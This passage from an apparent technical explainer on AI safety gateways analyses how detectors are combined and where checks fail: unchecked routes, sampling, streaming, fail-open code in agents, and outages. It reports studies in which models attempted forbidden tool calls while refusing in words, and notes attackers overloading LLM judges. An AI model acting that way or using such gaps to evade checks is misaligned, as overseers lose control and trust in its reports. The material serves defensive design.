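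A gateway can also send blocked requests to another detector, a second-stage judge, for review. In the earlier example, three detectors together block about 58,800 harmless requests in a million, along with nearly all of the 1,000 harmful ones. If the judge correctly clears 80% of the false blocks, about 11,800 remain. If it also wrongly clears 10% of the correct blocks, about 100 more harmful requests get through. The operator now relies on one judge that can overrule all the other detectors.

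Some second stages don't have this effect. CAITLYN, the system that Liang and colleagues built, first applies fixed rules and immediately blocks any text that matches one with enough confidence. Only the remaining text goes to an LLM, which can add blocks but never reverse one. The system therefore still follows the any-flag rule, in an order that saves computation. In the developers' tests, the rules alone made no false blocks, so the LLM had none to reverse, but the rules also caught only 3% to 48% of attacks, depending on the benchmark.

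Zhang and colleagues point out that such cascades keep the first detector's mistakes wherever that detector is confident. Anthropic's probe has this weakness with harmful exchanges that it scores low.

### Merging detectors into fewer calls

In its LLM stage, CAITLYN combines many detection prompts into two calls to the same model. Each call returns one verdict with a confidence score, and the system blocks if either verdict is "malicious". The model can assess several attack descriptions together instead of raising a separate alarm for each.

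In the developers' own tests, this cut false positives to 3.2%, from 6.8% with a separate call for each detector. The share of attacks caught was the same or up to 2.2 percentage points lower on three benchmarks, and rose from 65% to 82% on the fourth. Each check cost about a tenth of a cent, four to five times as much as the separate calls.

Some of the drop in false positives may be chance. When Liang and colleagues tested the two merged calls individually, one had a false-positive rate of 1.6% and the other 4.0%. If the verdicts stay the same, a system that blocks when either call flags the text can't have a rate below 4.0%, yet the reported rate is 3.2%. Either the model's verdicts must have varied between the tests, or the tests differed in some other way.

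On ASPI, a harder benchmark, the full system flagged 13% to 19% of harmless cases, depending on the agent, compared with 3% to 10% for a single LLM judge. The developers explain that ASPI's harmless conversations resemble attacks. The percentages rise in steps of about 3.2 points, which suggests that there were only 31 harmless cases and that the difference for each agent was one to four cases. However, the full system flagged more harmless cases than the single judge for all five agents.

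Merging also removes the separate verdicts, so the operator can no longer see which detection prompt caused a block or work out what the verdict would have been without that prompt.

### Choosing detectors for each request

SCOUT, the system that Zhang and colleagues propose, picks detectors according to the request:

1. It finds the ten most similar inputs in a store of 400 examples, with a record of how each detector did on them.
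2. A small language model uses these records to predict which detectors will judge the new request correctly.
3. SCOUT runs the chosen detectors in parallel and takes a vote, giving more weight to those with a better record.
4. If the vote is too close, GPT-4o decides, provided that the small model expects it to be right.

With $w_i$ for the weight of detector $i$ and $y_i$ equal to 1 if it flags the request and 0 if not, the vote is

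$$v = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The detectors' vote decides the outcome if $v$ or $1-v$ reaches the operator's threshold, which was 0.875 in the main test. If three detectors have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and only the first flags a request, then $v$ is 0.45 and $1-v$ is 0.55. Neither reaches the threshold, so the request goes to GPT-4o. The any-flag rule would have blocked it, and a simple majority would have let it through.

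In the researchers' own test, SCOUT missed 6.3% of attacks, compared with 11.8% for GPT-4o alone, and took 40% less time. But it blocked 7.2% of harmless inputs, compared with 2.1% for GPT-4o. At those rates, on the earlier mix of a million requests, SCOUT would miss 55 fewer attacks and block about 51,000 more harmless requests. The test inputs were deliberately difficult, so the real number of false blocks would probably be much lower. Still, an operator with mostly harmless traffic might prefer to run GPT-4o on everything and accept the delay.

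A lower threshold saves more time but blocks more harmless requests. At 0.55, SCOUT took 87 seconds for the whole test instead of 395, and passed only 79.5% of harmless inputs. The gateway also depends on the small model's predictions. If that model picks detectors that agree on the wrong answer, GPT-4o never receives the request.

### Asking a person

A human reviewer can use knowledge that no detector has, such as whether an employee's job includes testing the company's own security. The main limit is the number of requests to review. In the example of a million requests, the any-flag rule blocks nearly 60,000, and reviewing each for one minute would take about 1,000 hours. A gateway could send reviewers only the requests on which detectors disagree, but those are likely to be the hardest to judge.

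People are not fully consistent either. The two students who worked with Stranisci and colleagues agreed on 85% of decisions, but their κ was only 0.46, because most of that agreement could have happened by chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed's annotator changed 9 labels when labelling 124 answers a second time.

The disagreements may matter less for clear cases. The person who checked the LLM's labels for Yang's third collection disagreed with the LLM on 31 of 224 actions, but always by a single step on the scale of allow, warn and block. This is some reason to trust a reviewer with actions that are plainly safe or plainly destructive, as long as the agent can wait for the answer. None of these studies measured how well people review requests in a working gateway, where they would be under time pressure and most requests would be harmless.

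## What passes without being checked, or is checked too late?

In the tests described so far, every detector received the text it was meant to judge. On a working gateway, some traffic never reaches a detector, and adding another detector does nothing about that. If the gateway checks a share $c$ of harmful requests in time, and its detectors jointly miss a fraction $m$ of those, the share that gets through is

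$$L = (1-c) + c\,m$$

If an organisation checks 95% of harmful requests and its combined detectors miss 5% of those, 9.75% of all harmful requests get through. Halving the detectors' combined miss rate lowers this to about 7.4%, and even with perfect detectors, the unchecked 5% would still get through. Most of the gaps come from design choices and settings, so operators can often close them without better detectors.

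### Applications that call a model directly

Bifrost, the gateway described in Maxim AI's *Bifrost Guardrails*, applies its rules to every application and provider "routed through it". An application with its own key from a model provider can skip the gateway and call the provider directly. A developer may have set it up before the company had a gateway, or kept a key for testing. The gateway doesn't log these calls, so the operator may first notice them on the provider's bill.

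Closing this gap requires letting only the gateway hold the model providers' keys and blocking direct network connections from applications to those providers. Bifrost can keep the keys in a separate secrets store and give each application a virtual key that does not work at the provider. Without the network block, an employee could open a personal account and use a new key. For agents that do security testing, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* likewise recommends network and identity boundaries that do not depend on the agent's own checks.

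Where a check runs also affects whether it can be skipped. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, points out that some guardrail products are libraries loaded by the agent's own program. The library and the agent have the same permissions, so the agent's code can skip the check or change its result even if the library has no bugs. Since the 1970s, security engineers have wanted checks that nobody can skip, a property they call complete mediation. A gateway that runs as a separate service can provide it, but only if applications have no other route to the model.

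### Requests that the rules leave out

Requests and responses can also pass through the gateway unchecked. An example rule in Maxim AI's instructions applies only to web addresses that begin with "/v1/chat", so it would not cover requests sent to other addresses. The detector in Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* checks only inputs by default.

The gateway in TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* runs no detectors on speech or realtime requests. It also removes the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, before passing a conversation to almost all of its detectors. That is reasonable if the operator wrote the whole prompt, but if an application inserts retrieved documents or customer records there, those detectors never receive them.

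Bifrost can also check only a percentage of requests, to save time. If 5% of the harmful requests it checks get past every detector, checking 10% of requests lets through 90.5% of the harmful ones, and checking 90% lets through 14.5%, nearly three times as many as checking everything. Someone who sends the same request ten times has a 65% chance that at least one attempt goes unchecked if the gateway checks a random 90% of requests.

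Sampling is better suited to measurement than to protection. A 10% sample of the million requests in the earlier example would include about 100 of the 1,000 harmful ones, enough for a rough estimate of how common they are. An operator can protect the system by running the lightweight detectors on every request and using sampling only for detectors whose results go to a log. Bifrost's pattern rules and its detector for passwords and keys run inside the gateway without calling an outside service, so there is little reason to run them on only a sample.

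### Tool calls

To use a tool, an agent's model puts a structured request in its reply, and the agent's program then runs the tool. A gateway that checks only text does not check this request, and the action itself may never pass through the gateway. Help Net Security's *Traefik Triple Gate gains parallel safety pipelines* reports that a proxy for model traffic does not receive the actions that follow, while a proxy for tool calls does not receive the conversation that led to them. To address this, Traefik sells a gateway for each kind of traffic and connects them.

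This gap matters more because a model can refuse in words and still act. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated tools in fields such as finance and law. Every model sometimes attempted a forbidden call and then refused in its final message. This happened 219 times in several thousand runs even when the system prompt told the model to verify that an action was authorised before calling a tool. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested openly available models and found that 33.6% of their harmful lookups came with a written refusal in the same turn. A detector that read only the text would probably mistake such a reply for a refusal and let it through.

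In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matching harmful requests, once in plain chat and once with tools available. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. Command R's figure is low partly because it called tools on only 11% of harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe. Safety reminders in the system prompt reduced the problem for all five models, but Qwen's rate was still 39%. Some of the difference between chat and tool use may come from wording, because the requests in the tool condition named specific tools.

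Blocking forbidden calls did not make the models Cartagena and Teixeira tested attempt fewer of them. This is not very surprising, because the models learned of the enforcement only when it stopped a call. But it means a gateway can't rely on deterrence and has to check every call.

TrueFoundry's gateway has separate checks for tool calls and their results, and it waits for both. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails* page for its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, the SDK's tool checks cover functions that the developer defines, but not tools hosted by OpenAI or the built-in tools that operate a computer, run shell commands and edit files. The toolkit's input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and its output checks only for the last. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that has the side effect.

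### A single enforced path for tool calls

Governed MCP, the system that Son built, shows what it takes to make such a check unavoidable. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Son put the gateway in the kernel, or core, of an experimental operating system called Anima OS. Agents run in a sandbox and can reach files, the network or a tool only through functions that the kernel provides. Before any of these functions does something with a side effect, the gateway checks the call:

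1. It verifies that the call is well formed, that this agent may use this tool, and that the agent is within its rate limit.
2. A pattern filter searches the arguments for known signs of attack.
3. A general language model with about 7 billion parameters reads the call. The gateway compares the scores the model gives to two possible answers, such as "Safe" and "Dangerous", without waiting for it to write anything.
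4. The gateway applies twelve fixed policy rules.

The gateway also records each decision in a log. Everything except the language model takes about 11 millionths of a second in total. The language model takes about 358 milliseconds, and because a single lock protects it, it can judge only one call at a time. The most the gateway can check is therefore

$$\frac{1}{0.358\ \text{s}} \approx 2.8\ \text{calls per second}$$

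At 358 milliseconds a check, the model can handle about 2.8 calls a second. That is enough for one agent, which usually spends several seconds thinking between calls. But a hundred agents that each make one call every ten seconds would send 10 calls a second, and the queue would grow without limit. Even 2.8 may be too high, because Son measured the 358 milliseconds with the model running in ordinary software on the same machine. Inside Anima OS, on a different set of prompts, a check took 2.6 seconds on average, or about 0.4 calls a second. Faster hardware or several copies of the model would help. An operator without either may be tempted to exempt some calls, which would then pass unchecked again.

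Son also counted the paths from agents and programs to the rest of the system. Of 59 paths, 43 go through the gateway and 10 don't need to, because they only read descriptive information or touch nothing protected. The other 6 reach data or messages without a check. They are system calls, which agents in the sandbox cannot make, and Son plans to add checks to them. Son claimed in the first version of the paper that all 123 paths were covered, but has withdrawn that claim. An operator of an ordinary gateway could similarly list every route from an application to a model or tool and test each one.

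Some harm gets through even when the gateway checks every call. In a test of 101 calls that Son wrote and labelled, the gateway stopped 30 of 37 dangerous calls and wrongly blocked 9 of 64 harmless ones. Without the language model, it stopped only 10 of the dangerous calls, so the enforced path depends heavily on one detector. The gateway also does not yet check what tools return, so it would miss a prompt injection in a web page.

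### Harm spread over several steps

The language model in Governed MCP judges each call separately. An agent may have good reason to read a customer's file and to send an email, but not to email the file to a stranger. Son lists such sequences among the threats the gateway should handle, but a model that judges each call separately can't reliably detect them.

Conversations have the same problem. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues describe attacks in which every message looks harmless and the purpose emerges only over several turns. TrueFoundry's detectors receive the whole conversation by default, but an application can set its request to have them check only the last message or the last few. TrueFoundry warns against checking only the last message in agent systems, because one request may add several tool results followed by a user message, and the tool results would go unchecked.

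Rechecking the full history with every request takes more computation than checking only the newest message. In a chat with 20 user messages and a reply to each, the first request contains 1 message, the second 3 and the last 39, so a gateway that rechecks everything processes 400 messages in total, compared with 20 if it checks only the newest. Checking the last ten messages takes much less computation than checking the full history, but it misses the beginning of a long attack.

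Vendrell Farreny and colleagues propose that the gateway record each session and set limits for the whole session, for example on the total amount of sensitive data that can leave or the number of jailbreak attempts a user can make. They consider this the hardest part of the design because it often needs another language model that is given the session history and the application's purpose. They give no measurements of how well it works.

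### Input checks that finish too late

A detector can reach the right verdict after the damage is done. TrueFoundry documents the order in which its gateway handles a request:

1. Detectors that rewrite the prompt, for example to remove personal data, run first, and the gateway waits for them.
2. The gateway sends the rewritten prompt to the model. Meanwhile, the detectors that only judge the prompt start work.
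3. If one of them objects while the model is still working, the gateway cancels the model request.
4. If none objects, the reply goes through the output detectors and then to the application.

This order can still keep a harmful answer from the user but, like LiteLLM's checks during the call, it protects secrets poorly. Suppose an employee pastes in an unreleased financial report, and a detector needs 300 milliseconds to recognise it. By then the model provider has probably received the report, and cancelling the request does not undo that. The log would still record the request as blocked. TrueFoundry's page also states that input checks always run before the gateway sends the request, but the order it describes makes this true only of detectors that rewrite the input.

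An agent can also act before a late verdict arrives. OpenAI's Agents SDK runs input checks in parallel with the agent by default, and its documentation warns that the agent may already have used tools by the time a check flags the input. Developers can change one setting to make the agent wait for the checks.

A synchronous check, which has to finish before anything else happens, addresses both cases but adds delay. If the check takes 0.3 seconds and the model call takes 3 seconds, waiting for the check makes the request 10% slower. Writer, which documents similar options, notes that checking first is faster overall when the detector blocks the request, because the model call never starts. An operator could run the sensitive-data detectors first and the others in parallel with the model call. On TrueFoundry's gateway, that means setting the sensitive-data detectors to rewrite the text, because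 the gateway waits for detectors that do so.

### Streamed replies

Many applications stream replies, showing the text as the model writes it. TrueFoundry's gateway skips all output checks on these replies instead of holding them back to check them. Streaming is a setting in the application's request, so a developer who turns it on to make a chatbot feel faster also turns off the output detectors, perhaps without knowing it.

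Other gateways check the stream in pieces. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In the default mode, the gateway holds each piece until the detectors have passed it. In the other, it releases each piece immediately, checks it in the background, and blocks the rest of the reply if a detector flags something. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a similar choice and warns that violating text may briefly appear.

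The table compares the options for a 500-token reply, assuming the model writes 50 tokens a second and a check takes 0.3 seconds.

| Method | First text appears after | Checks | Text that can escape before a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole reply | 10.3 s | 1 | None |
| Hold 50 tokens at a time | 1.3 s | 10 | Earlier pieces that passed |
| Release at once, check every 50 tokens | No added delay | 10 | Earlier pieces, plus about 65 tokens |
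| Stream without output checks | No added delay | 0 | All 500 tokens |

Operators of Kong's gateway choose how many tokens it holds at a time. With a buffer of 10 tokens, users would see the first text after half a second, but the same reply would need 50 checks. Small pieces may also be harder to judge. If the detector receives each piece without the earlier ones, it may miss a harmful instruction split between two of them.

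The right choice depends on how much harm a few words can do. If a chatbot is rude for a second before the gateway cuts it off, the damage is small. A credit card number takes up far fewer than 65 tokens, so a background check would usually find it after the user had received all of it. AWS does not support masking sensitive information in its background mode. Replies that may contain such data need a buffer large enough for the detector to receive the whole number at once.

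## What happens when a detector does not answer?

A detector may return no verdict even when it receives the right text in time, and the any-flag rule doesn't cover this case. If three detectors clear a request and the fourth crashes, no detector has flagged the request, but only three of the four have cleared it.

When a detector does not answer, a gateway that fails open forwards the request, and one that fails closed blocks it. The two policies have the same results as long as every detector answers, so an operator may not find out which one the gateway follows until a detector fails to respond.

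### How a failure turns into "allow" or "block"

Many detectors run as separate services that the gateway calls over a network. Such a call can fail in several ways:

- **Timeout.** The detector does not answer before the gateway's deadline.
- **Server error.** The detector's service returns an error code, usually in the 500s, for example because it has run out of memory.
- **Rate limit.** The service refuses the call, usually with code 429, because the gateway has sent too many. If the limit is 100 checks a second and traffic peaks at 150, a third of requests get no verdict. Retrying them at once adds to the load.
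- **Unreadable reply.** The service answers normally, but the reply contains no usable verdict. An LLM judge may reach its length limit before it gets to the verdict, or refuse to discuss the request at all.

Timeouts, server errors and rate limits are easy to recognise, so the gateway can apply whichever policy the operator has chosen. An unreadable reply looks like a normal answer, and the outcome then depends on what the code searches for. If it blocks on finding the word "unsafe", an empty reply passes. If it forwards the request only when the whole reply is "safe", an empty reply leads to a block. (Searching for "safe" anywhere in the reply would not work, since "unsafe" contains it.)

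The same gateway can block a request after one kind of detector failure and allow it after another. Traefik's gateway rejects a request if a detector returns an error. But in Traefik Labs' example settings for IBM's Granite Guardian, a safety model that answers "yes" or "no", the gateway blocks a request only if the reply contains "yes". If the model returned an empty reply without an error code, the request would presumably pass.

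*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang et al., 2026) reports a similar check in STORM, an open-source research agent. STORM asks a model whether the user's topic is appropriate and tells it to answer "Yes" or "No". The code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so it accepts the topic if the model replies with a lowercase "no" or refuses to answer.

Judges probably refuse most often on harmful material. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the main grader declined to judge some answers, and the second grader rated 70% of those harmful. A gateway that counts a judge's refusal as "allow" may therefore let through some of the worst requests.

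### Why an error must not look like a verdict

*Lightweight Safety Without the LLM Tax* (Gorripaty, 2026), a post on TrueFoundry's blog, describes a simple way to distinguish a detector's verdict from a failed check. TrueFoundry's gateway calls a small service that runs detectors from Guardrails AI, an open-source library. If a check finishes, the service returns code 200 (success), with a verdict of true (allow) or false (block) in the body of the reply. If a check fails, the service returns a code in the 500s, and the gateway applies the operator's "Fail on error" setting.

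If the service instead caught its own errors and returned "true", the gateway could not distinguish a broken check from a harmless request, and "Fail on error" would have no effect. The log would show an ordinary allow verdict, so a detector could be broken for weeks and its record would look the same as if it had found nothing.

Turning errors into block verdicts also causes confusion. The operator sees a sudden rise in blocks that looks like an attack, and an agent may reword a harmless request when it only needed to retry. Traefik's gateway avoids this by returning code 403 for a block and 500 for a failed check.

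Weng and colleagues found a more serious case in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. An optional component, the policy enforcer, uses a model to check whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model must return one of three decisions: allow, deny or ask the user. Five of the six return paths in the enforcer's code allow the call, including when the model's reply is empty, when the code can't parse the reply, and when the request to the model fails.

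Two guards later in the program fail closed if a checker raises an error. But the enforcer has already converted every failure into an ordinary allow verdict, so neither guard is ever triggered. A reviewer who read only the guards would wrongly conclude that the program fails closed. This finding applies to the version that Weng and colleagues examined, and a later version may behave differently.

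Gemini CLI also has a separate check based on fixed rules, which follows the opposite convention. Some of the rules require the user's approval. When the program runs without a user present, it treats these rules as denials, according to Gemini CLI's *Policy engine*.

A verdict can also arrive correctly and have no effect. In Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, the policy engine denied a forbidden click in every test run, but the code that carries out clicks never read the decision. Gorripaty mentions a different problem, a known fault in Guardrails AI version 0.9.3 that makes checks overwrite each other when several are added to one guard. The TrueFoundry service avoids this by running each check separately. An overwritten check returns no error, so a gateway that fails closed would not detect its absence.

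### How often agents' code fails open

The Gemini CLI and STORM examples come from a study of 40 popular open-source agent systems, published in October 2026. Weng and colleagues examined 496 places where these programs call a language model. Missing checks are hard to find by reading code, since they leave no trace in it, so the researchers used LLM agents to work out separately what each call needs and what it has:

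1. One agent read the code around a call and described what the call is for, leaving out any checks it contained.
2. A second agent, which never received the code, used this description to list the conditions the program should enforce.
3. A third agent listed the checks that the code actually contains.
4. A fourth compared the two lists.

Three of the researchers reviewed the results of each step, some in full and others by sample. The programs did not fully meet 63% of the 2,699 conditions that the calls required. Although 82% of the calls had checks both before and after them, only 5.3% met every condition.

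Weng and colleagues use the term "fail-open handling" for code that responds to an invalid reply by substituting a default or passing the failure on as a normal result. It occurred in 30 of the 40 systems and accounted for 146 of the gaps. It also caused 57 of the 130 cases (44%) in which a program permitted exactly what a condition forbade.

The cause seems to be that these programs mostly try to recover after a call. The researchers counted 479 checks that handle errors or retry, but only 114 that test whether a value is on an approved list or within a range. Recovering is sensible when a call is meant to shorten a conversation, since continuing without the summary does little damage, but continuing without a safety check removes the protection.

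Not all of the 146 gaps are broken safety checks, because most of the calls in the study do other work and some defaults are harmless. For example, JARVIS, a general-purpose agent, makes no tool call if the model's reply lacks a "yes". The researchers found that 23 of the gaps were in code that someone could exploit. Repairing the fail-open handling itself would have narrowed the route to harm in only one case and closed it in none.

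But that test probably understates the risk for a gateway. It traced harmful values from a model's reply into the rest of the program, while a detector that fails to answer passes on no harmful value and only leaves something else unchecked. The test also excluded flaws that appear only outside the default settings, which would rule out an optional component like the Gemini CLI enforcer. So the study is good evidence that developers often write code that fails open, but not of how much harm that code lets through.

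### Hours without service, or without a check

Suppose a gateway and four detectors each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently of one another. If all five have to work, the service is available for

$$0.999^5 \approx 0.995$$

of the time. Over a 30-day month of 720 hours, a gateway that fails closed therefore blocks all requests for about 3.6 hours. Its own outages account for 0.7 of those hours, and the detectors' outages for the other 2.9.

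If the gateway fails open, the service stops only during those 0.7 hours. But the share of time when the gateway works and at least one detector doesn't is

$$0.999 \times (1 - 0.999^4) \approx 0.004$$

or about 2.9 hours. During that time, the gateway forwards requests with a check missing.

The detectors may not fail independently. If all four are LLM judges on the same provider, one outage can stop them all. The table compares the two cases, assuming that the shared provider also works 99.9% of the time and that the judges have no other failures.

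| Hours in a 30-day month | Four independent detectors | Four detectors on one provider |
|---|---|---|
| Failing closed: service stopped | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Failing open: service stopped | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Failing open: at least one check missing | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Failing open: every check missing | Practically none | 0.7 |

Sharing a provider looks like an improvement for a gateway that fails closed, because fewer separate things can break. But in a gateway that fails open, it replaces 2.9 hours of slightly weaker protection with about 43 minutes of no protection. An operator who chooses detectors for availability alone could easily end up with the shared provider.

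### Missed deadlines

Slow answers can affect many more requests than outages do. If four detectors run in parallel and each misses its deadline 1% of the time, independently of the others, the share of requests that lack at least one verdict is

$$1 - 0.99^4 \approx 3.9\%$$

Out of a million requests, that is about 39,400. Under the uptime figures above, outages of the detectors would affect only about 4,000.

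Agents make this worse because one task involves many calls. An agent that calls the model 20 times triggers 80 checks, and the chance that at least one misses its deadline is about 55%. If the gateway fails closed and the agent gives up at the first error, more than half of such tasks fail. Retrying each missed check once would reduce the failure rate to 0.8% if the second attempt were independent of the first. The attempts often aren't independent, because a detector that is slow from overload will probably still be slow a moment later.

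A longer deadline produces fewer missing verdicts but makes requests wait longer when a detector fails. Traefik's example settings allow each detector 5 seconds, although the company gives minimum processing times of 30 to 200 milliseconds for the NVIDIA detectors it supports. If one of those detectors hangs, every request waits the full 5 seconds, even if the gateway then fails open. With 10 requests arriving each second, about 50 would be waiting at any moment, compared with 2 when the detector answers in 200 milliseconds. A gateway can limit this backlog if it stops calling a detector after several failures in a row and tests it occasionally until it recovers.

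If timeouts strike at random, failing open has little effect on the overall miss rate. In the earlier example of an uneven stack, detector A catches 95 of 100 harmful requests, and the others catch 70 without it. If A misses its deadline on a random 1% of requests and the gateway fails open, the stack's miss rate rises from 5% to

$$0.99 \times 5\% + 0.01 \times 30\% = 5.25\%$$

But timeouts are not always random. Long requests take longer to judge, and harm may be more common among them. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can also overload LLM judges deliberately, so that a gateway with a hard limit on the judge's work either loses the check or refuses legitimate users. Against an attacker who could reliably make A miss its deadline, this stack's miss rate would be 30%.

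### What products do when a check fails

Vendors handle unresponsive detectors differently, and some let the operator choose. Google Cloud, for example, documents an optional FailOpen setting for a policy check that uses a language model. With the setting on, an error in the check does not trigger the guardrail.

| Product | If a detector returns an error |
|---|---|
| AI Security Gateway | Forwards the request by default |
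| Databricks | Blocks the request |
| Traefik | Rejects the request with code 500 |
| TrueFoundry | Follows the "Fail on error" setting |
| Google Cloud's LLM policy check | Does not trigger if FailOpen is on |

Gorripaty recommends turning "Fail on error" off, so that the gateway continues without the failed check, and calls this "the safe default". Gorripaty's reason is that the gateway can distinguish an outage from a block. This is a good reason to believe that real blocks still take effect with the setting off, but the missing check is still just as important.

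The advice is least convincing for the detectors in Gorripaty's example that look for personal data and for passwords and access keys. Nobody can take back a key once it has reached an outside provider. These detectors also run locally without relying on outside services, and they usually finish in under 100 milliseconds. They should rarely fail, so failing closed would rarely disrupt the operator's service. The toxicity classifier in the same example is a better candidate for failing open.

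Traefik's gateway applies one policy to every detector in a parallel group. As soon as one returns an error, the gateway cancels the other checks and rejects the request. Operators can't exempt less important detectors, although the company's press announcement suggests they can. Taken literally, the rule covers even a detector that only records matches, so a crash in a tool added for monitoring could stop the service.

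LiteLLM's gateway can connect to about 50 detectors, many of them hosted by other companies. LiteLLM's catalogue describes what each detector checks but not what happens if it fails to answer. An operator who combines several detectors should find this out for each one, because one connector could treat a timeout as "allow" and another as "block". The surest way is to make each detector fail in a test.

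### Systems designed to fail closed

General security guidance favours failing closed. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws, lists failing open as a weakness (CWE-636), and both OWASP, a non-profit for software security, and NIST, the American standards institute, recommend that security controls fail into a secure state. This advice developed around controls such as password checks, which are almost always right when they work. A detector that wrongly flags 3% of harmless requests is less reliable, so an operator may reasonably be less willing to stop a service when the detector does not answer.

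Governed MCP, the tool gateway that Son built into an operating system, denies every tool call on the whole system if its language model has not loaded, has run out of memory or is stuck. It blocks even harmless calls, such as reading a public file, until the model recovers. The gateway also will not start if the loaded model can't express the two possible answers as single tokens, because the check compares their scores.

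The policy covers only failures that the gateway can recognise. Son notes that it does not help if the model returns a well-formed but wrong score, and relies on a calibration test at startup and the fixed policy rules for that case. The gateway denies every call when the model is down, but is much more lenient when the model answers. It then denies a call only if the model rates it dangerous with more than 90% confidence. Between 70% and 90%, it allows the call and logs a warning.

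Blocking everything can be dangerous when the system controls a machine. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a gate for robots that take their plans from a language model. A person signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects and places. The gate compares each action with the mission, a second gate checks physical safety, and the robot acts only if both accept. The first gate rejects an action if a signature is invalid, a field is missing, its information about the robot is out of date, or its own code raises an error.

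A robot arm that loses permission to move while pressing on something may do more damage by staying where it is. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore allow a small set of emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. A separate policy sets narrow conditions on when the robot may use them. The designers thus choose what the robot does when it fails closed, instead of leaving it to whatever happens when commands stop arriving.

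They also warn that if the gate crashes, the robot's controller must not carry out the model's original command. They recommend sending every command from the model to the motors through the gate, so that none can bypass it when it crashes. In 240 attack trials, two language models proposed 109 unauthorised actions, and the gate rejected all of them. Those trials tested the gate's decisions while it was running, so they don't show what happens when it crashes.

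### Choosing by risk

The case for failing open is that harmful requests are rare. In the earlier example, 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. Because of detector outages, about 4,000 of a million requests would miss at least one check, but only about 4 of those would be harmful, and the detectors still working might catch some of them. A gateway that fails closed would refuse nearly 4,000 harmless requests to stop those few. After a few such outages, the operator might also remove the detector.

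However, a gateway that fails open loses its protection without anyone noticing. An outage that stops the service brings complaints within minutes and gets repaired, but a missing check can last until somebody reads the logs. The estimate of 4 harmful requests also assumes that harmful requests are no more common during a detector's failures than at other times, which would not hold if someone had caused the failure.

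The two sides can be put into one comparison. Suppose one detector has not answered and the others have cleared the request. Let $h$ be the share of harmful requests among those that lost the check, and $m$ the share of harmful requests that the remaining detectors miss. Leaving aside harmless requests that the remaining detectors would block anyway, it is better to block if

$$h\,m\,C_{\text{harm}} > (1-h)\,C_{\text{block}}$$

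where $C_{\text{harm}}$ is the cost of letting a harmful request through and $C_{\text{block}}$ the cost of refusing a harmless one.

In the uneven stack, losing detector A raises $m$ to 0.3. With $h$ at 0.001, blocking is better only if letting a harmful request through is at least 3,330 times as bad as a false block. A rude reply from a chatbot probably isn't that bad, but an agent deleting a company's database could easily be far worse. If someone is causing the timeouts and 5% of the affected requests are harmful, the threshold falls to about 63 times.

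The result is different if the missing detector is B, which catches nothing that A doesn't. The remaining detectors still miss 5% of harmful requests, the same share as when B works, so failing closed on B would add outages without adding protection. If missed requests did enough damage to justify blocking all traffic while B is down, they would also justify blocking it when every detector answers, and the service would never run.

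An operator therefore needs to set the policy separately for each detector and each kind of request. The policy should depend on how much the detector adds to the others and, for requests, mostly on whether anyone can undo the result. Failing closed makes sense when an agent could make a payment, delete a file or leak a key, because the result is permanent and the agent can usually wait a minute before trying again. Failing open makes more sense when a person asks a shopping assistant about delivery times, since they are unlikely to wait and little can go wrong if one of four checks is missing.

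However, blocking a reply may do more harm than sending it unchecked, for example when a service advises people in distress. The operator could follow Chepuri and Srivastava's example and prepare a fixed response that needs no check, such as the number of a staffed helpline.

A gateway has options between forwarding a request as usual and refusing it. If the detector for personal data fails, the gateway could send the request to a model on the company's own servers, so the text stays within the company. LiteLLM has a detector that reroutes requests like this when it finds sensitive data. An agent could keep its read tools but lose its write tools until the checks are working again. The gateway could also fail open for a few minutes, long enough to cover a brief fault, and then start blocking requests. These options work only if the gateway can detect that a verdict is missing, which it can't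 do if a connector has reported the failure as "allow".

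## What happens when the gateway itself fails or is compromised?

When a detector does not respond, the gateway forwards or blocks the request according to the operator's policy. If the gateway itself fails, it may be unable to apply any policy. The consequences depend on whether the gateway has stopped, is misconfigured, or is under someone else's control.

| Event | Service | Protection | Stored credentials |
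|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway stops | Every application behind it loses its models | Nothing passes unchecked, unless people find another route | Stay secret |
| It runs with a wrong configuration | May continue normally or stop | May be missing without any error | Stay secret, unless the mistake exposes them |
| Someone else controls it | Usually continues | The intruder can read traffic and turn off checks | The intruder can copy them, and they work until somebody revokes them |

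### Outages that began in a check

Two large outages in 2025, one at Cloudflare and one at Google, began in software that checks requests. Cloudflare's network carries ordinary web traffic, and the Google service checks calls to the company's cloud products. Neither outage involved a gateway built for AI, so the lessons for AI gateways are inferred from the similar design.

At 11:20 UTC on 18 November 2025, visitors to websites behind Cloudflare began to get error pages. Cloudflare (2025) rules out an attack and traces the failure to a change in permissions that made a database write duplicate entries into a data file for the company's bot detector, which estimates whether a request comes from a person or a program. The file doubled in size and went out to every machine in the network. Cloudflare's chief executive, quoted in Willison (2025), explains that the software failed because the new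 file exceeded its size limit. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, found that the errors occurred when the bot detector tried to evaluate requests.

According to Stas in Ops (2025), a summary of Cloudflare's report, the main recovery took a little over three hours, until 14:30, and full recovery took almost six, until 17:06. The bad file crashed one version of the program that forwards Cloudflare's traffic, but an older version, also in use, kept working and gave every request a bot score of 0. If a customer had a rule that blocked requests with low scores, it would have blocked everyone. An operator who watched only for crashes would have missed these false verdicts.

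Google's outage on 12 June 2025 followed a similar course. Google's incident report, which Ventrata copied to its own status page and Willison (2025) quotes in part, gives this sequence:

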